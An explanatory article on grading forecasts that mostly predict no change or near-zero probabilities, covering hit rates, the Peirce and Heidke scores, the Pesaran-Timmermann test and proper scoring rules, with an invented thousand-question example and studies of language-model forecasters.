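# Evaluating directional and near-zero forecasts from AI models: hit rates, proper scoring rules and calibration tests

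## Forecasts that mostly say "no change"

Forecast evaluation compares forecasts with what later happened, usually to judge how much the forecaster knew. This is difficult when one outcome is far more common than the rest. On most days a share price barely moves, most people with a job still have it a month later, and most of the disasters people worry about do not happen in any given year. Someone who always answers "no change" or "almost certainly not" will be right about most such questions without reading them. Meteorologists have argued over how to grade such forecasts since a set of tornado forecasts in 1884. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers ask language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) to forecast share prices, household spending and political events. People also make forecasts about AI itself, such as how often a model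 will produce a harmful answer or whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and many of their estimates are very small.

A neutral forecast is a forecast of no change, a value near zero, or a probability near zero. These are answers to different questions and need different checks, even though they can sound alike.

### Directions, small numbers and small probabilities

A directional forecast says whether a share price will be up, flat or down after a set period, such as a week. "Flat" usually means a price change within a band around zero, because a price almost never ends exactly where it started. Karaoglu and Gowda (2026) used such a band in *Can News Predict the Market?*, which tested whether language models could predict price moves from financial news. They set each share's band at half its recent daily volatility (the typical size of its daily moves), multiplied by the square root of the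 number of trading days ahead, and counted any move inside it as neutral. They wanted a neutral class because many short-run price changes are ordinary market noise, and a system with weak evidence ought to be able to abstain. In their final test, 93 of 192 cases ended neutral, so answering "neutral" every time would have been right 48.4% of the time. The five models they tested were right between 30% and 38% of the time.

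A forecast can also be a number, such as the return on a share over the coming week. A forecast of 0.1% is formally a forecast of a rise, but for most purposes it means that little will happen. Language models tend to give such answers. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models tools for looking up prices and news and asked them to forecast returns on large US companies. For the models without special training in the task, the median ratio of the forecast move to the actual move, ignoring direction, was between 0.14 and 0.44. Guo and colleagues count this as a weakness, but it is not obviously a mistake. If a share is about as likely to rise 5% as to fall 5%, the average of the possible returns is close to zero, even though the actual return will be far from it.

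For many quantities, the neutral number is the last known value. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on US household surveys and compared them with a no-change forecast, a standard benchmark in economics. That forecast is the most recent figure for a household's spending, and zero for the household's response to a policy such as a tax rebate.

A forecast of zero can also be well informed. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents estimate US economic statistics before their release. One of their measures uses the gap between an agent's estimate and the median estimate of professional economists, which is in effect a forecast of how far the official figure will surprise the market. An agent that copied the economists' median would forecast a surprise of zero every time, though its estimates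 would draw on their expertise.

Probabilities near zero are a different case, such as a 1% chance that an AI system causes a serious incident at a particular company this year. If no incident follows, forecasts of 0.01%, 1% and 5% all look good, and one year of outcomes is hardly enough to distinguish them. Some of the probabilities that matter for AI are much smaller still. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with the chance that a model produces a specific harmful output, which may lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Running the model and counting such outputs then takes too much computation, and some estimation methods return exactly zero. The difference between zero and one in a million matters in practice, because a model that gives ten million answers a day would produce about ten harmful ones daily at the higher rate.

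Whether a probability is near zero also depends on the period it covers and the size of the event. A risk of 1% a year, if the years are independent, comes to about 22% over 25 years. Some forecasts about AI risk are far from zero. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts).

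### Base rates, and forecasting without reading the question

An outcome's base rate is the share of questions on which it occurs. Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* reports that 73.3% of all settled questions on Polymarket, a website where people bet money on future events, have ended in "No". The artist and software engineer Sterling Crispin built a trading program around this base rate, called Nothing Ever Happens, which only bets on No.

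Crispin's program is close to a neutral predictor, a forecaster that gives the neutral answer with certainty on every question. It has lost money, and the prices explain why a high base rate is not enough. A No contract pays one dollar if the event fails to happen. At a price of 75 cents, the buyer has to be right three times in four to break even, which is slightly above the base rate. Crispin therefore capped the price at 65 cents, but No is presumably often that cheap on questions where other traders have reason to expect a Yes.

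A base-rate forecaster gives the base rates as its probabilities on every question, so on Polymarket it would put 26.7% on Yes each time. It too ignores what each question is about. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared six language models with a forecaster of this kind on 3,000 Polymarket questions, because a constant forecast can do well when one outcome is much more common than the other. On the more recent questions, Anthropic's four Claude models beat it by a small margin. Of the two older Qwen models from Alibaba, the larger was statistically indistinguishable from it and the smaller did worse.

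Language models sometimes behave like neutral predictors, though nobody designed them to. One task in HouseholdBench is to predict whether an unemployed person will have a job, still be unemployed or have stopped looking for work a month later. About half of the people remained unemployed, but three leading models predicted that outcome for 94% to 100% of them. One of the three, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gave the most common answer in every case on five of the nine tasks that called for a category. Yet it came fourth of fifteen forecasters in Huang and colleagues' overall ranking, which also covers forecasts of numbers and probabilities. Many neutral answers on one type of question are therefore weak evidence that a model has little relevant knowledge.

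The base rate of "no change" depends partly on how the question defines it. *Predicting Stock Price Direction on Earnings Announcement Days using Multi-modal Deep Learning* (Noseda, Soldati and Paina, 2026) counted any move smaller than 3% as neutral, and about 67% of its cases fell inside that band. A narrower band would have produced fewer neutral outcomes from the same prices. In the stock tests of *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, "neutral" meant a change of less than 5% and "strong" a change of more than 15%. Strong moves made up the vast majority of outcomes, so a cautious forecast was usually wrong, but leading models still avoided predicting strong moves.

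Sometimes the forecast that needs no knowledge is a constant direction rather than "no change". *A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (2026) describes a system that correctly predicted the direction of share prices a year ahead 97.6% of the time. However, the data came from a long rising market, and the system did no better than always predicting "up".

### Calibration, discrimination and three ways of measuring

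A forecaster can be good at calibration, discrimination, or both. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% probability will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between calibration and discrimination with an invented papal election, in which forecasters give each of 100 cardinals a probability of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 wins, but has no discrimination. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her calibration looks worse, because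 20% of her 10% forecasts came true, but most people would prefer her forecasts. Part of her apparent miscalibration is due to the small sample. If one of the five front-runners wins about half of all such elections, her 10% forecasts will be calibrated in the long run.

The usual measures pick up these qualities to different degrees.

- A hit rate measures the share of forecasts whose stated category, or direction, turned out right.
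- A scoring rule measures how good a probability forecast was in the light of the outcome, by turning the two into a number.
- A calibration test measures how far stated probabilities depart from observed frequencies, usually by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities and counting how often the event happened in each group.

Most serious work uses proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster can expect to do best by reporting her true probabilities. In weather forecasting and medical testing, "hit rate" often means the share of actual events that the forecaster predicted. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses the term this way, and uses "misclassification rate" for the share of forecasts that turned out wrong. When changes are rare, a predictor that always forecasts "no change" has a hit rate of zero in this sense, even though nearly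 all its forecasts are right.

### A thousand invented questions

With real data, it is hard to know how much a forecaster could have known, and luck affects every comparison. An invented set of 1,000 questions avoids both problems. Each question asks whether a quantity, such as a share price, will rise, stay flat or fall. The quantity stays flat in 900 cases, rises in 50 and falls in 50.

On 100 "signal-up" questions there is evidence of a coming rise, and on 100 "signal-down" questions there is equally strong evidence of a coming fall. The remaining 800 are "quiet" questions, with no evidence of either. The table gives the true chances in each group. Outcomes match these chances exactly, so luck doesn't affect the group totals.

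| Group | Questions | True chances (up / flat / down) | Outcomes (up / flat / down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-up | 100 | 35% / 60% / 5% | 35 / 60 / 5 |
| Signal-down | 100 | 5% / 60% / 35% | 5 / 60 / 35 |
| Quiet | 800 | 1.25% / 97.5% / 1.25% | 10 / 780 / 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 5% / 90% / 5% | 50 / 900 / 50 |

The evidence helps predict moves. The 200 signal questions are a fifth of the set but contain 80 of its 100 moves. When a signal question ends in a move, the move goes the way the evidence pointed seven times out of eight. But "flat" is always the most likely outcome, with a 60% chance even on a signal-up question.

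Five forecasters answer all 1,000 questions.

| Forecaster | Signal-up | Signal-down | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | flat, with certainty | flat, with certainty | flat, with certainty |
| B | 5% / 90% / 5% | 5% / 90% / 5% | 5% / 90% / 5% |
| S | 35% / 60% / 5% | 5% / 60% / 35% | 1.25% / 97.5% / 1.25% |
| D | up | down | flat |
| E | up | down | up or down, by guessing |

N is the neutral predictor and B is the base-rate forecaster. S reports the true chances, which are the most anyone could know before the outcome. D can tell the three groups apart just as well as S, but gives only a direction, without a probability. E has the same evidence as D but never answers "flat", so it guesses on the 800 quiet questions, where it has no evidence for either direction.

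N and B could produce their forecasts without reading the questions. S and D contain more information, because they identify the 200 questions where a move is most likely and the probable direction of each move. But the most likely outcome under S is "flat" for all 1,000 questions, just as it is under N. Which measures detect the extra information in S and D?

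## Hit rates and tests of direction

In July 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. For three months that spring he had forecast, usually for eight-hour periods, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, adds up his results.

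| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley graded his tornado forecasts by hit rate and was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

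Yet Finley clearly had some skill at forecasting tornadoes. Tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts and less than 1% of his other forecasts. If he had made the 100 tornado forecasts at random, he could have expected about two to come true. Gilbert thought Finley's mistake was to treat the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, even though tornadoes were very rare.

### Why the neutral predictor wins

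The same thing happens with the 1,000 invented questions. S has to give a single category here, so the table uses the one to which S assigns the highest probability.

| Forecaster | Flat outcomes forecast correctly (of 900) | Moves forecast correctly (of 100) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| S, likeliest category | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| D | 780 | 70 | 85% |
| E | 0 | 80 | 8% |

D correctly predicts 70 of the 100 moves and N predicts none, but D has the lower hit rate because it wrongly predicts a move on 120 signal questions where the outcome is flat. Even on a signal-up question, "flat" is more likely than "up", so answering "flat" gives a higher expected hit rate.

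The chance of a hit is the probability of the category that the forecaster names, so always naming the most likely category gives the highest expected hit rate. A hit rate can serve as a scoring rule for probabilities if a forecast earns one point when its most likely category occurs and nothing otherwise. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because reporting the true probabilities gives the highest expected score, but so do many other reports. On a signal-up question, S's forecast of 35% / 60% / 5% and N's forecast of 100% "flat" both earn 0.6 points on average.

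*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced a forecasting benchmark for language models, criticises several recent studies for grading forecasts by accuracy, also called the hit rate. Accuracy suits tasks with a definite answer to find, such as deciding whether a picture contains a cat. Future events are partly random, so even a perfect forecaster will often see the less likely outcome happen.

A high hit rate can also come from a long-run trend. *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) investigates a version of TimesFM, a pretrained time-series forecasting model, that had appeared to predict the direction of share prices about 80% of the time. That figure came from only about 45 test periods. Cheung recreated the conditions with many more shares and a horizon of 128 trading days, about six months. The model was right 62.6% of the time, while always predicting a rise would have been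 right 70.4% of the time.

Cheung's remedy is to subtract the hit rate of "always up" from the model's. This is much better than comparing the model with a coin toss, but it doesn't solve the problem in the invented data. D's hit rate is 5 percentage points below N's, even though D has useful evidence and N has none. A forecaster with a negative difference names the right category less often than a constant answer would, but its forecasts may still contain information.

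Studies still commonly compare hit rates with the 50% expected from random guessing. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked four AI chatbots each month which of the 35 shares in Spain's main index would beat the index. The chatbots were right 55.4% of the time on average with a simple prompt and 57.9% with a more structured one. The paper compares these figures with 50% but does not report how many of the shares beat the index. If 58% of them fell short of it, which is quite possible when a few large companies drive an index's return, answering "no" every time would have done as well as the structured prompt.

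Two nearly identical hit rates can also reflect very different amounts of knowledge. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 descriptions of people from a US household survey and had it predict whether each person owned their home and whether they smoked. Its predictions were wrong 24% of the time for home ownership and 23% of the time for smoking. The researchers then estimated how much survey data a conventional statistical model would need to do as well. It needed data on at least 590 people for home ownership, but they could not rule out that one person was enough for smoking.

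A model trained on one person can do little more than repeat that person's answer for everyone. Sometimes that person will be a smoker, and the model will be wrong about most people. So if such a model matches GPT-4's hit rate of 77% on average, always answering "non-smoker" would have a higher hit rate than GPT-4.

Forecasting the most common outcome tends to raise the hit rate, whether or not that outcome is neutral. In *LEAF*, where most outcomes were strong moves, leading models that avoided forecasting them often did worse than random guessing on the five-category test for medium-sized companies.

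### The Peirce and Heidke scores

Gilbert first ignored the correct forecasts of "no tornado". He divided Finley's 28 hits by the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, a tornado occurred, or both, which gave a score of 0.228. He then subtracted the number of hits expected by chance from both numbers, which lowered the score to 0.216.

In November 1884 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a score for forecasts in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and someone guessing at random had made the rest. The score is the share of forecasts made by the infallible forecaster.

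To find it, call that share i, and suppose the guesser forecasts a tornado on a fraction r of occasions. Together they forecast a share i + (1 − i)r of the tornadoes that occur. They also raise false alarms on a share (1 − i)r of the occasions without one. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves i, so:

Peirce score = hits / (hits + misses) − false alarms / (false alarms + correct negatives)

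For Finley this is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or about 0.52. A forecaster who was infallible on 52% of occasions and guessed on the other 48%, predicting a tornado in about 5% of those guesses, would have the same record.

Another score from the same debate starts from the hit rate, H. Let C be the hit rate that a forecaster could expect by chance, if the forecasts had nothing to do with the outcomes but named each category just as often as before. Then:

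Heidke score = (H − C) / (1 − C)

Finley's H is 96.6% and his C is 94.7%, which gives about 0.36. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle published this formula in 1888, long before it was named after Heidke, but he did not recommend it. According to Murphy, he thought success rates for such different kinds of forecast should not be averaged. He wrote that removing the effect of chance from the average "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

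The Heidke and Peirce scores both extend to three categories. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, show that both have the numerator H − C and differ only in how they define a perfect performance. The Heidke score divides by 1 − C, and the Peirce score divides by 1 − R, where R is the chance hit rate of a forecaster who names each category exactly as often as it occurs.

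For D, the chance hit rate is:

C = (10% × 5%) + (80% × 90%) + (10% × 5%) = 73%

Each term multiplies how often D names a category by how often that category occurs. R is the sum of the squared base rates, 81.5%. D's hit rate of 85% is 12 points above chance. Its Heidke score is therefore 12/27, or 0.44, and its Peirce score is 12/18.5, or 0.65. N's hit rate and chance hit rate are both 90%, so it scores zero on both measures.

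D knows more than N and scores higher on these measures. But S, like N, scores zero if it always names its most likely category, because its answers are then the same as N's. S could do better by choosing answers to maximise the Peirce score. Each answer adds to the numerator the probability of the category named, minus that category's base rate. On a signal-up question, "up" adds 35 − 5 = 30 points and "flat" adds 60 − 90 = −30. On a quiet question, "flat" adds 7.5 points and either direction loses 3.75. The best answers are therefore "up" on signal-up questions, "down" on signal-down questions and "flat" on quiet ones, which are the answers D gives. A forecaster with S's knowledge would submit N's forecasts to maximise the hit rate and D's to maximise the Peirce score.

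With only two categories, the same reasoning means that a forecaster should predict an event whenever its probability is above its base rate. For rare events, this encourages many false alarms. In Finley's data, a miss lowers the score by 1/51 and a false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so one miss has the same effect as about 54 false alarms.

Suppose Finley had issued 512 more tornado forecasts, of which 12 caught tornadoes he had missed and 500 were false alarms. His Peirce score would have risen from 0.52 to 0.58, even though the share of his tornado forecasts that came true would have fallen from 28% to 7%. His Heidke score would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.09.

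Ebert and Milne think the Peirce score's heavy penalty for misses is appropriate when events are severe as well as rare. They compare two sets of forecasts that are both 98.8% accurate. The first set misses one event and raises five false alarms, while the second misses five events and raises one false alarm. Both sets have a Heidke score of 0.619, but the Peirce score is 0.823 for the first and 0.498 for the second. For avalanches, which are their main concern, most people would prefer the first set.

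They also argue that a forecaster's job is to fit forecasts to events, so a score should hold the number of actual events fixed when defining perfect performance, as the Peirce score does. The Heidke score corrects for chance using the forecaster's own mix of forecasts, even though a perfect forecaster would usually have a different mix.

The argument about fit seems sound, but the argument about the harm from each type of error is weaker. Misses may well be worse than false alarms, but the Peirce score weights the two errors by the base rate alone. An event ten times rarer is not necessarily ten times worse to miss. Someone who knows how much harm each error does should weight the errors by that harm instead.

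Many studies of language models report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rates on questions whose correct answer is Yes and those whose correct answer is No. It equals (1 + Peirce score)/2, so giving the same answer every time scores 0.5. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports balanced accuracy for five models on about 6,000 yes-or-no questions each. The published rates imply that about 43% of the correct answers were Yes, so answering "No" every time would have been right about 57% of the time.

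| Model | Share of "No" answers | Hit rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No" | 100% | 57% | 0.500 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80% | 52% | 0.476 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 50% | 0.516 |

(The first two columns of figures follow from the paper's published rates.) GPT-OSS 20B, a small and older OpenAI model, has a slightly higher hit rate than GPT-5.4, but only because it answers "No" much more often. GPT-5.4 has the higher balanced accuracy, but its 0.516 corresponds to a Peirce score of only about 0.03, so it could barely distinguish questions whose correct answer was "Yes" from those whose correct answer was "No".

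### The Pesaran-Timmermann test

A positive Peirce or Heidke score could still be luck, especially with few questions. Economists often use Pesaran and Timmermann's 1992 test to check whether the gap between the hit rate and the chance hit rate, which these scores also use, is larger than luck would usually produce.

The usual version has two categories, such as "up" and "not up". The documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, sets out the calculation. Let p be the share of outcomes that are "up", q the share of forecasts that are "up", and n the number of forecasts.

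1. Find the hit rate, H.
2. Find the chance hit rate, C = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).
3. Find the variance that H − C would have if forecasts and outcomes were unrelated. The library's formula simplifies to 4p(1 − p)q(1 − q)/n.
4. Divide H − C by the square root of that variance.

If the forecasts contain no information about direction, the result follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A value above about 1.64 would occur by chance 5% of the time.

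For example, D forecasts "up" on 10% of questions and the quantity rises on 5%, so C is 86%. D is right about "up" or "not up" 92% of the time, which is 6 points above C. The standard error of this gap (the square root of its variance) is 0.41 points, so the test statistic is about 14.5.

With three categories, H and C are the same as in the Heidke score, so D's gap is 85% − 73% = 12 points. The variance now has a term for every pair of categories, including each category paired with itself. Each term is the pair's covariance among the forecasts times its covariance among the outcomes. The covariance of a category with itself is its share times one minus its share, and the covariance of two different categories is minus the product of their shares. D's terms add up to 0.0374. Dividing by 1,000 questions and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.61 points, so the test statistic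 is 19.6.

| Forecaster | Hit rate | Chance hit rate | Heidke score | Peirce score | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| D | 85% | 73% | 0.44 | 0.65 | 19.6 |
| E | 8% | 5% | 0.03 | 0.16 | 6.0 |

The test is undefined for N because it measures the relationship between changes in the forecast and changes in the outcome, and N's forecasts never change. The gap between N's hit rate and chance is zero, and so is the variance, so the last step divides zero by zero. The undefined result is not evidence that N's forecasts are bad, and a report should not list it as a failed test.

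Forecasts close to zero can cause the same problem in a way that is harder to notice. statsmodels classifies every number above zero as "up" and everything else, including exactly zero, as "not up". A model that forecasts a return of 0.1% for every share therefore always forecasts "up", and the test is undefined. If its forecasts vary between −0.1% and 0.1%, the test treats them the same as forecasts of −10% and 10%.

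Passing the test shows that forecasts contain some information about direction, but not that they are good forecasts. E passes easily but is wrong on 92% of questions. Cook (2014), in a teaching guide for economists, compares two artificial sets of 100 forecasts. One has a mean squared error of 11 but fails the test, with a statistic of 0.75. The other has a mean squared error of almost 45,000 but passes, with a statistic of 10.05. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by combining direction and size in a single score, which gives no credit to a forecast of exactly zero.

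The formula above also assumes that the questions are independent, which is rarely true of share prices. Ten months of forecasts for 35 Spanish shares make 350 forecasts, but these provide less evidence than 350 unrelated forecasts because shares in the same index tend to be affected by the same news. Long horizons reduce the evidence further, because fewer separate periods fit into the data. Cheung makes no claim of statistical significance at the six-month horizon because there were so few cases in which either the model or "always up" was right and the other was wrong.

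### Counting only the questions where something moved

One response to the problems caused by the 900 flat outcomes is to drop them and grade forecasters only on the 100 questions where the quantity moved. N then scores zero, which seems fair, but E now beats D by 80 to 70.

Both correctly predict 70 moves on the signal questions. E's other ten correct answers come from the 800 quiet questions, 20 of which ended in a move. E guessed half of those 20 correctly. Its guesses on the other 780 were wrong because nothing moved, but this way of grading leaves them out.

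*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem. If people judge forecasters only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy, and careful forecasters look incompetent. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, the press paid a lot of attention to economists who had predicted it. Judging them fairly would also require counting the crises they predicted that never came.

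A simulation in the paper shows how large the effect can be. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it. Another always forecasts zero, the long-run average. A third, the "extremist," knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 times the typical spread of the outcomes.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
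|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all outcomes the extremist is by far the worst of the three, but on the highest 5% it is the best.

The problem comes from selecting questions by their outcomes, which nobody knew when making the forecasts. Lerch and colleagues note that selecting by the forecast does not cause this problem. D forecast a move 200 times and was right 70 times (35%), while E forecast a move 1,000 times and was right 80 times (8%). D does much better on this measure, but a forecaster could score even higher by forecasting a move only when almost certain of one and missing the other moves.

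It is also legitimate to leave out flat outcomes and ask which way something will go if it moves. E's 80% is the best anyone could expect on that question, since the quiet questions contain no evidence about direction. But the forecasters need to know in advance that they are being asked this. D would then have guessed on the quiet questions too and done as well as E.

Selecting test cases by outcome can also make a test easier than it looks. Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, had language models predict whether the US Federal Reserve would raise, hold or cut interest rates. They chose 15 raises, 30 holds and 15 cuts, so answering "hold" every time would score 50%. They left out every meeting whose decision matched the one before or after it, because they considered long runs of the same decision too easy to predict.

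But the models also saw the previous two decisions. In this sample, a decision is never the same as the one before it. A forecaster who noticed this could answer "hold" after every change in rates, and guess between "raise" and "cut" after every hold. If raises and cuts never directly followed each other, the forecaster would be right on all 30 holds and about half of the 30 changes, for a hit rate of about 75% with no knowledge of the economy.

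For forecasts that name a single value, Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to put more emphasis on extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. They see weighted scoring rules as a way to do this for probability forecasts.

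## Proper scoring rules for directions and rare events

S and N had the same hit rate because a hit rate doesn't depend on how sure each forecaster was. A scoring rule uses the probabilities, so it can reward S for reporting a higher chance of a move on the signal questions.

Forecasters may get a better score by misreporting what they think. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. In 1956 John McCarthy clearly stated the condition that statisticians now call propriety, under which no report has a better expected score than the probabilities the forecaster believes. If every other report has a worse expected score, the score is strictly proper.

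### The Brier, log and ranked probability scores

scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to a Python library, gives the standard definitions. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the forecast probability of "yes", and let y be 1 if the answer turns out to be "yes" and 0 if it is "no".

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln(p) if the answer is "yes", and −ln(1 − p) if it is "no"

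Lower Brier and log scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.01 and a log score of 0.105 if it doesn't happen, or 0.81 and 2.30 if it does.

With three categories, the Brier score adds up the squared differences for all three. If the quantity rises on a signal-up question, S's forecast of 35% / 60% / 5% scores (0.35 − 1)² + 0.60² + 0.05² = 0.785. The log score uses only the probability of what happened, so S scores −ln(0.35) = 1.05. (With two categories, the sum counts the same error twice and gives double the yes-or-no Brier score. The yes-or-no figures below use the single square.)

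Neither score accounts for the order of the categories. If the quantity rises, a forecast of "flat" with 100% probability has a Brier score of 2, and so does a forecast of "down" with 100% probability, although "flat" was closer. The ranked probability score corrects this by adding the squared errors of two probabilities, the probability that the quantity falls and the probability that it falls or stays flat. When the quantity rises, neither event has happened, so the "flat" forecast is wrong only about the second and scores 1, while the "down" forecast is wrong about both and scores 2.

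The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes only a few lines. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is q and the forecaster reports p. The expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot control q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only reporting the true chance gives the best expected score. With three categories, the same argument applies to each category, and for the ranked probability score it applies to each of the two yes-or-no questions.

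The first term is the penalty for the forecaster's error, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster knows the true chance. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a perfect forecaster should therefore not expect a score of zero. A score of exactly zero requires every forecast to be 0% or 100% and correct, which in medical prediction is more likely to indicate a mistake in the analysis than a perfect model.

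For the log score, the expected cost of reporting p when the true chance is q is:

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is also zero only when p equals q, but it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, while the Brier score depends on their difference. Near zero, the ratio can be huge even when the difference is tiny.

### Scores for the thousand questions

| Forecaster | Brier score | Ranked probability score | Log score |
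|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.200 | 0.100 | infinite |
| B | 0.185 | 0.095 | 0.394 |
| S | 0.142 | 0.075 | 0.272 |

On all three scores, S is clearly ahead of B, and B is ahead of N, so the scores reflect the information in S's forecasts that the hit rate did not.

However, N does almost as well as B on two of the three scores, even though it gives a move zero probability and 100 moves then happen. Its Brier score is only 0.015 worse than B's. B gives 5% / 90% / 5% and N gives 0% / 100% / 0%, so N's errors are 5, 10 and 5 percentage points, and their squares add up to 0.015 (0.05² + 0.10² + 0.05²). On the ranked probability score, the gap is 0.005. A reader who saw only these two columns could easily conclude that N is only slightly worse than B. Under the log score, N's average becomes infinite at the first move.

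D does well on the Peirce score but gives no probabilities. If its answers count as certainties, its Brier score is 0.300, much worse than N's, because it is wrong on 150 questions and each wrong certainty scores 2. Someone who knew D's record could replace each answer with how often each outcome follows that answer, which would give S's forecasts and score. A proper score evaluates the probabilities a forecaster reports, which may be much worse than those someone else could work out from the same answers.

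### When the true chance is 1%

The table shows the expected cost of different reports when the true chance of an event is 1%.

| Reported chance | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00010 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.00010 | 0.036 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.00040 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.00810 | 0.071 |

When an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.1% understates the risk tenfold, but this worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.00008. Saying 51% when the true chance is 50% worsens it slightly more, by 0.00010, even though the first mistake is far more serious for most purposes.

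The two scores also rank mistakes differently. By the Brier score, 0.1% and 0% are both better forecasts than 3%, but by the log score, 3% is better than 0.1%, and 0% is the worst forecast possible. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) state in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that, for any event with a true chance below 50%, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance.

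More data would not resolve this disagreement. A proper score guarantees only that the true probabilities rank first in the long run. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so the choice of score has to reflect what the forecasts are for. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may suit earthquake alarms, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may suit problems where overconfidence is less dangerous. Among forecasting websites, Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

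### How many questions it takes

A difference in expected score is useful only if there are enough questions to detect it. Suppose the true chance of the event is 1% on every question, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 0.1%. The second forecaster scores slightly better on most questions, because the event doesn't happen, but the first scores much better on the few where it does.

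Serafini and colleagues give formulas for the average and the variance of this difference. Let a be the difference in scores when the event doesn't happen and b the difference when it does:

average = a + q(b − a)

variance = q(1 − q)(b − a)²

The standard error of the average difference after n questions is the square root of variance/n, so the average difference equals two standard errors when n = 4 × variance / average².

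| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of 0.1% if nothing happens | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| Advantage of 1% if the event happens | 0.018 | 2.30 |
| Average advantage of 1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| Standard deviation per question | 0.0018 | 0.23 |
| Questions needed for two standard errors | about 2,000 | about 1,100 |

Even these numbers are too low to detect the gap reliably, because if the expected gap is exactly two standard errors, the observed gap will be smaller than that about half the time. Rarer events also require more questions. Telling a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, when 0.1% is correct, takes about 20,000 questions with the Brier score and 11,000 with the log score.

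The log score needs fewer questions here, but it has no general advantage. When each forecaster gives the same probability every time, both scores depend only on how often the event happened. The 1% forecast gets the better Brier score if the event happens on more than 0.55% of questions, which is halfway between the 1% and 0.1% forecasts. For the log score, the threshold is about 0.39%. A true chance of 1% is further from 0.39% than from 0.55%, so the log score needs fewer questions to show which forecast is better. If the true chance were 0.1%, the Brier score would need fewer.

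Small samples can also make significance tests misleading. With a true chance of 1%, there is a 37% chance that nothing happens in 100 questions. The 0.1% forecast then scores better than the 1% forecast by the same amount on every question. Because the differences do not vary, their estimated standard error is zero, and a routine significance test would show overwhelming evidence for the wrong forecaster.

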